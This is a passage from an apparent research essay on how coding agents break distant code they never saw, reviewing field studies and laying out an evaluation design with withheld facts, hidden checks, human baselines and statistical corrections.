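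Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a possible fix and 4.5% had a confirmed one. Half of the fixes within the 30 days came in the first week. Over a shared period, the confirmed rate was 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for humans. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

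The difference is probably real for those months, but it doesn't measure hidden breakage alone. A confirmed fix may complete a half-finished feature instead of repairing something that used to work. Many of the faults may also have been easy to see but missed because nobody looked. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. The agents studied are also more than a year old.

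*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, suggests that such gaps may instead arise because developers are busier when they use AI. Developers followed AI-labelled pull requests with a bug fix within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often than other pull requests, but they also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often. The remaining difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance. The study did not check whether a fix was related to the earlier change, so it can't rule out a real difference in faults. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did check, which makes busyness a less convincing explanation for their result.

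### Does agents' code last?

Other researchers measure how long lines of code survive before someone changes them. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests and analysed them in 88 ways. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, developers changed its lines sooner than human-written lines in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. But those analyses treated every line as independent, even though a single commit often changes hundreds of lines in one project. After the researchers allowed for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

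Neither result shows how much the agents broke. Developers change lines for many reasons, and a harmful line can survive for years. A developer restoring the missing invoices would probably edit the invoice job, so the agent's new line in `get_rate` would count as code that lasted.

Reverts, in which a project undoes a change, are a stronger sign of trouble. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study by Kraishan that found more reverts for Devin's pull requests, even though no agent's code needed more follow-up changes than human code. But a project may revert a change for reasons other than a fault. Developers are also more likely to repair a change than to undo it once other code depends on it.

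### Why field data undercount hidden breakage

A fault appears in these studies only if somebody notices it, somebody fixes it, and the researchers connect the fix to the change that caused it. The skipped invoices could go uncounted at any of these steps. A customer who receives no invoice may not complain, and the loss may not show up in the accounts until the end of the quarter, after the 30 days are over. If a developer then repairs the invoice job, the fix will be in a file that the agent never touched, so the search for fixes to the same files would miss it. The search would also miss most other repairs to callers that an agent overlooked, and those repairs matter most here.

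The study can greatly undercount hidden breakage. Suppose 10% of agents' changes contain hidden breakage, developers fix half of it within 30 days, and half of those fixes edit a file that the agent had changed. The study would then find a rate of 2.5%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their confirmed rates as lower limits.

They also argue that the comparison between agents and people holds because they searched for both groups' fixes in the same way. That is true only if the search misses the same share of each group's faults. The true gap is wider than 1.62 if agents break distant code more often than people do, because the search then misses a larger share of the agents' faults, and narrower if people do so more often.

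It is also unclear whether a person or an agent introduced some faults. Codex doesn't sign its commits, and an agent's pull request counts as human work if it has no recognisable mark. Outside researchers usually can't see changes in private projects, which presumably include much of the world's billing software.

Even a perfect list of regressions would not show how many happened because the agent had seen only part of the code. A pull request records what the agent changed and how it described the change, but not which files it opened, what it lost when its context was compacted, or what it remembered from training. An agent that never saw the invoice job could submit the same change as one that read it and misunderstood it. A project's own account can explain more, as Sumner's does for the regressions in Bun.

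Session logs could supply part of what is missing. Wang and colleagues mention SWE-chat, a collection of 13,000 real coding sessions. To use them, researchers would have to link each session to faults discovered weeks or months later, then work out which facts the agent would have needed to avoid those faults.

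## What evaluation would isolate the breakage caused by a partial view?

To show that a partial view causes breakage, an evaluator has to vary what the agent knows, hold everything else constant, and check code that the agent may never have read. Researchers have tried most parts of the design below separately, by withholding facts, disguising repositories, hiding tests or having other agents search for differences, but nobody appears to have combined them.

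### Change one fact and nothing else

In the billing system, one line in a configuration file, `lookup = "rate"`, connects the invoice job to `get_rate`. An evaluator could give the same agent the same request under three conditions:

| Condition | Configuration file | Note in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Contains the line | States that the invoice job calls `get_rate` and expects `None` |
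| Findable | Contains the line | Describes an unrelated job at the same length |
| Withheld | Lacks the line, as if it existed only on the production server | Describes the same unrelated job |

The hidden checks always use the full configuration. If agents break the invoice job more often when the fact is withheld than when it is supplied, the missing fact causes the extra breakage. The findable condition is closest to ordinary work. If agents break the job as often in that condition as when the fact is withheld, they are missing something they could have found, and better searching might help.

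The unrelated note is a control, because a longer prompt or any mention of configuration might make an agent more careful. Mohammadi and colleagues include such controls in an experiment they propose but have not run. They would also copy a run just before the edit and continue each copy under a different condition, so that the copies share the same history. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to compare ways of reporting test failures to a model. Each reporting method started from the same first draft, so differences between drafts could not affect the comparison. Two of the reporting methods did equally well, with six wins each and 453 ties.

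The task should still be solvable when the fact is withheld. In this example, the agent could notice that the job builds a function name from a setting it can't see, and make the job handle both `None` and an exception. It could also report that the setting is missing from its view. When success is impossible, as it was with the random numbers in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator learns only whether agents guess or stop.

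In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took real issues from SWE-bench Verified and two newer benchmarks and added one of five kinds of information to the prompt: where to edit, which calls lead to the error, which functions the fix uses, the tests for the fix, or the existing regression tests. Every kind raised the success rate, with the tests for the fix helping most and the regression tests least. But Li and colleagues took this information from the reference patches and the benchmarks' own tests, so some of it gave away part of the answer. They also judged success by those tests, which would miss a broken caller that no test covers.

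### Hold the tools and the budget fixed

Every condition needs the same model, harness, tools and limits. Li and colleagues allowed 120 steps per task. When one agent gathered information for another, they split these into 50 steps for gathering and 70 for the fix. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) points out that equal clock time is not enough, because one set-up may use more processors, tokens or human attention in the same period.

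The step limit should also be generous, because agents in the withholding experiments searched more when facts were missing. Under a tight limit, some agents would run out of steps while searching, and the evaluator could mistake those failures for the effect of the missing fact itself.

RefactorPlatform, released in September 2026, is a harness that lets an evaluator vary such factors separately. Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *RefactorPlatform*, used it to run the 100 RefactorBench tasks while changing the model, the detail of the request, the search tools, or the use of sub-agents (helpers to which the main agent can delegate work). These are the results for one model, qwen3.6-flash:

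| Request | Tools | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Basic | 73% |
| Short | Basic | 64% |
| Vague | Basic | 48% |
| Detailed | Search index that keeps functions whole | 86% |
| Detailed | Search index that cuts code at fixed lengths | 57% |
| Detailed | Sub-agents | 66% |

The better index raised the pass rate by an average of 9.5 points across four models, and the cost per successful task barely changed. The cruder index did worse than no index, so giving an agent a search tool can't be assumed to have the same effect as giving it a fact directly.

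These results do not measure hidden breakage, because RefactorBench's tests examine the structure of the edited code and never run the project. A search index also changes access to thousands of facts at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. Each figure comes from a single run per task. But the platform already isolates each run and logs what the agent did, so an evaluator could add the three conditions above as another factor and replace the tests.

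### Choose unfamiliar code and plant the dependencies

If the model memorized the project during training, it may still use facts from a file that the evaluator has removed. Rewording the request is not enough to prevent this. When Chen and colleagues reworded the issues but left the code unchanged, two models' scores stayed the same and a third fell by only 2.0 points. The evaluator also has to rename things in the code, or else write new code.

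Even invented code can be guessed. One of Mohammadi and colleagues' invented libraries followed conventions common in the languages Rust and Elm, and models that saw none of its files most often got 3 of the 12 requirements right. It is sensible to first try each task on a model with no files, because whatever it gets right doesn't depend on the planted fact.

The evaluator then plants callers at known distances from the function that the agent will edit. Distance means the number of links an agent must follow, not the amount of text in between, which made no difference in the earlier experiments. The evaluator should vary distance separately from how visible each link is. For example, the invoice job is only one call away from `get_rate`, but a text search cannot find it, while a tax report might be three calls away with every function's name written out in full. With equal numbers of near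 and far callers, each either visible or concealed, the evaluator could tell whether distance or concealment makes agents miss them.

*WitnessGym* (2026) varies difficulty in a comparable way. It plants bugs, rewrites the surrounding code in one to ten steps, and asks agents to write a test that exposes each bug. Four agents' success rates fell by 15 to 21 points between one step and ten. Two weaker agents' rates did not fall at every stage, so planted distance is at best a rough measure of difficulty.

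Planting is easy to get wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues rejected two of eight random seeds because a withheld number matched another number in the task or could be confused with one. They chose at random which facts to withhold, because an agent that meets only missing facts at the start may give up on the rest. They also discarded runs from four earlier versions of their sandbox, in which agents could read answer keys or the results of other trials. The names of the tests had also revealed some of the rules.

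### Hide the checks and test them

The agent can see the billing system's 40 tests. The hidden checks compare the old and new systems on other situations, including an invoice in an unlisted currency. Liang and colleagues split the tests into visible and hidden sets by type of behaviour, because a random split could put nearly identical cases in both sets. They ran the hidden tests once, after the agent had finished.

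*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* shows how hidden tests can leak into an agent's workspace. In its first run, the researchers graded each request inside that workspace, which left the tests there for the next request. In the second, they saved the agent's work, then graded a disposable copy. The leaked tests raised scores by four to five points for two models, both on the agents' own code and on the developers' code. The score gap between the two kinds of code did not change, but an evaluator could not have known that in advance.

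The agent still has to know what counts as success. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes test cases, which an evaluator may hide, from requirements, which should be public. The request to keep the billing system working as before covers the invoices, but it would not cover a hidden check for particular wording in an error log.

Before any agent runs, the evaluator should try the checks on versions with known answers:

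| Version | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Untouched repository | Invoices match, but `get_rate` does not raise an exception |
| Correct patch | Passes everything |
| Correct patch that raises `UnknownCurrency` instead of `KeyError` | Passes everything |
| Patch that leaves the invoice job unconverted | Passes the 40 tests but fails a hidden check |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) likewise asks whether a benchmark includes both a solver that completes every task and results for a trivial agent. Such controls can find large errors. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes one in τ-bench, where agents help simulated users by changing records in a database. The scoring function loaded the correct solution into the database to work out the right answer, and left it there. Chen's software scored each run afterwards, so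 it read the correct solution instead of the agent's work. It recorded a success rate of 94.3%, but replaying the agents' actions gave 65.5% and changed which agent came first. An agent that did nothing would also have passed the database check, which would have exposed the fault.

### Give developers the same tasks

People also break callers they don't know about, so an evaluator needs a human comparison to tell whether agents handle missing facts worse than people do. The developers in that comparison should be new to the project, because someone who has maintained the billing system for years already knows about the invoice job. They should work under the same conditions, limits and checks as the agents.

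A developer who has learned about the invoice job can't forget it, so each developer should do a task under only one condition, chosen at random. An agent can start afresh each time, so it can do the same task under every condition.

Existing human baselines are small. Gautam and colleagues had one developer attempt RefactorBench with five minutes per task, and that developer solved 87%. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on building applications, had two people attempt each task under a flexible four-hour limit and graded their work the same way as the agents'. Its agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. However, the participants could use Claude Code, so the comparison was partly between an agent and a person with an agent. Researchers studying partial views would need to decide whether to compare agents with people working alone or with people using agents.

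### Count every run

Each run ends in one of four ways: preserved behaviour, visible failure, hidden breakage, or a stop or specific report. An agent that edits nothing and reports nothing counts as a visible failure, because `get_rate` still returns `None`. A run with both visible and hidden faults also counts as a visible failure, because the reviewer would not accept it.

The evaluator should report all four outcomes as shares of all runs. This invented example, with 100 runs per condition, shows why:

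| Outcome | Fact supplied | Fact withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour preserved | 80 | 32 |
| Visible failure | 8 | 50 |
| Hidden breakage | 8 | 8 |
| Stop or report | 4 | 10 |
| Hidden breakage among passing runs with no report | 8 of 88 (9%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

Among the runs that pass the tests without a report, the breakage rate more than doubles, even though the number of runs with hidden breakage does not increase. The rate rises because withholding the fact turns sound runs into visible failures, which leaves fewer passing runs in the denominator. Conversely, if the hardest tasks fail visibly when the fact is missing, only easy ones pass, and the rate among them may fall even though the missing fact does harm.

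This problem also occurs in medical trials. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) explains that if a treatment affects who survives, comparing only the survivors does not generally show the treatment's effect. RefactorPlatform is an example with AI agents. When Ben Amor and colleagues made sub-agents available, the main agent used them on 81 of the 100 tasks and passed 70.4% of those, but only 47.4% of the other 19. The 70.4% leaves out 19 tasks that may have been harder, so the researchers also reported the overall rate of 66%.

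The rate among passing runs is still useful to a reviewer who wants to know how likely a passing change is to be broken. To find out what the missing fact caused, the evaluator should compare shares of all runs.

### Correct for imperfect checks

Hidden checks make mistakes too. Their sensitivity is the share of broken runs that they flag, and their specificity is the share of sound runs that they leave alone. If the true breakage rate is π, the rate they report is

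observed = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first term covers real breakage and the second covers false alarms. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for medical tests:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the hidden checks flag 20% of runs, with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 98%. The true breakage rate is then (0.20 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.77 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.75, or 24%. In 1,000 runs, 240 would be broken. The checks would flag about 185 of those and about 15 of the 760 sound runs, for a total of 200, which matches the 20% flagged.

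The hidden checks matter only for runs that passed the visible tests without a report, so the correction applies to those runs. If those runs make up 75% of the total, a corrected rate of 24% among them equals 18% of all runs.

The 77% in this example is the share of planted bugs that the benchmark's tests caught in Microsoft's mutation experiment. It is a doubtful estimate of the share of an agent's real mistakes that hidden checks would catch, because planted bugs differ from real ones and these were all in lines the agent had edited. Having a language model write the bugs does not fully remove the first difference. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that such bugs still bear limited resemblance to real ones. The method in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) comes closer to hidden breakage, because it keeps only bugs that pass the visible tests and fail a stronger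 hidden set. But it discards any bug the hidden tests miss, so it can't be used to measure what those tests miss.

It is therefore better to report a range. With 20% observed, the formula gives:

| Sensitivity | Specificity 95% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | 47% | 50% |
| 60% | 27% | 31% | 33% |
| 77% | 21% | 24% | 26% |
| 90% | 18% | 20% | 22% |

If the evaluator knows only that sensitivity is between 40% and 90%, the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 50%. The evaluator could estimate sensitivity better using real breakages by agents that were found by other means, such as careful human review.

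Specificity also needs to be estimated from a large sample. If one of 50 known correct patches fails the checks, the estimated specificity is 98%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to almost 100%. With a sensitivity of 77%, that interval alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 26%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a group of pregnant women, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the formula lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

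The formula can also give a negative breakage rate. This happens if the checks flag 20% of runs but the evaluator believes their specificity is 75%, because false alarms alone should have produced about 25%. At least one of the figures must then be wrong or unusually far off by chance. If the checks flag nothing, the formula cannot recover the breakage they missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge found no defects in a batch of conversations where people confirmed 23 defects. The same paper warns against mixing units. A sensitivity measured per planted bug does not match a breakage rate measured per run, since one run can contain several faults.

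### When the checks err differently in each condition

An evaluator comparing two conditions has to know how well the checks perform in each. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that looked accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. On one comparison, it measured a difference of 9.3 points, while a separate language-model rater measured 2.3. Correcting each condition separately did not help much in the case Crayton tried, giving a difference of 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

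Planted dependencies avoid much of this problem. The evaluator knows exactly what the invoice job should send, so a direct check of that job can be almost perfect and needs little correction. Detecting breakage anywhere else depends on the general checks, whose sensitivity is uncertain. It makes sense to report the two kinds of breakage separately and to base the main comparison on the planted callers.

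### Compare each task with itself

Some tasks are much easier to break than others, so the evaluator should run every task under both conditions and compare the results in pairs. Suppose there are 60 tasks:

| | Intact with fact withheld | Broken with fact withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Intact with fact supplied | 36 | 14 |
| Broken with fact supplied | 4 | 6 |

Of 60 tasks, the agent causes hidden breakage on 20 (33%) when the fact is withheld and on 10 (17%) when it is supplied. On 42 tasks, the outcome is the same in both conditions. Of the other 18, 14 break only when the fact is withheld and 4 break only when it is supplied.

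If the fact had no effect, each of those 18 tasks would have been equally likely to go either way. The chance of 14 or more going in the observed direction would then be 4,048 in 262,144, or 1.5%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.03 (an exact McNemar test). The estimated effect is 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 30, so the evidence favours a real effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

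The result is also fragile. If one task had gone the other way, the split would have been 13 to 5 and p would have been about 0.10.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied the same test to the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. The ten best entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, which left only 164 of the 500 to tell them apart. A large benchmark can therefore contain few tasks that help distinguish agents. Liu and colleagues stress that failing to find a difference does not show that two agents are equally good.

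Keeping only tasks on which a pilot found an effect exaggerates the result. Liang and colleagues left an early pilot out of their main results because they had chosen its three tasks partly based on how the models had performed on them. On 11 tasks chosen without looking at the results, feedback came into play in only 21 of 110 cases and led to four repairs. The evaluator should finalize the tasks, outcome rules and statistical test before the main runs.

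### Repeat the runs

An agent can break the invoice job on one attempt and not on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis implies that with 500 tasks, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a one-point improvement about 36. With the same number of runs, a study of 60 tasks could detect only much larger effects.

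Running the same tasks more times does not add independent comparisons. If an agent attempts each of 60 tasks five times per condition, the evaluator has 60 independent comparisons, not 300. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with five tasks and three repeats. Averaging the repeats left five pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the billing study, the evaluator would calculate each task's breakage rate under each condition and test the 60 differences. The McNemar test above would no longer apply, because each task would have a rate instead of a single result under each condition.

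### Severity and cost

Two conditions can produce the same number of breakages even if the breakages in one are much more serious. Because the evaluator plants the callers, they can decide in advance how serious it would be to break each one, and place equal numbers of serious and minor cases at each distance. The report should then give the breakage rate for each severity level, since a single weighted total would depend heavily on the weights.

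Sixty tasks, two conditions and five repeats make 600 runs. With the better search index, Ben Amor and colleagues paid between $0.11 and $1.23 per task, depending on the model. At those prices, 600 runs would cost between about $70 and $740. Adding the findable condition would raise the cost by half. Stronger models and longer tasks would cost more, and at CodeTaste's limit of $11 per task, 600 runs could cost up to $6,600.

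Checking may cost more than running the agents. If six agents each searched every result for up to an hour, as in SWE Refactor Bench, they could spend 3,600 hours on the 600 runs. The evaluator could instead have them search a random sample of the passing runs, with the same share from each condition. Human developers would also be expensive. Two people per task and condition, at an hour each, would need 240 hours.

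### Realism and control

In code written for the experiment, the evaluator knows every dependency, but the code may be simpler and tidier than a real billing system. In a real project, nobody has a full list of the facts an edit needs.

A reasonable compromise is to take a real but little-known project, rename its parts, and add a few callers written in its style. The agent must then handle the ordinary messiness of real code, while the evaluator still knows which facts to supply or withhold. A smaller set of unaltered private projects, with dependencies their maintainers already know, could show whether the effect is similar outside the experiment.

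The experiment can estimate how much withholding a relevant fact raises the risk of hidden breakage. Even a realistic version would not show how often agents break things in everyday work, because the evaluator decides how many callers to conceal. Suppose that withholding the fact raises the chance of hidden breakage by 17 percentage points, and that 5% of real refactorings involve a caller like the invoice job that the agent does not see. Partial views of that kind would then add hidden breakage to just under 1% of refactorings. The 5% would have to come from a separate study of real projects.
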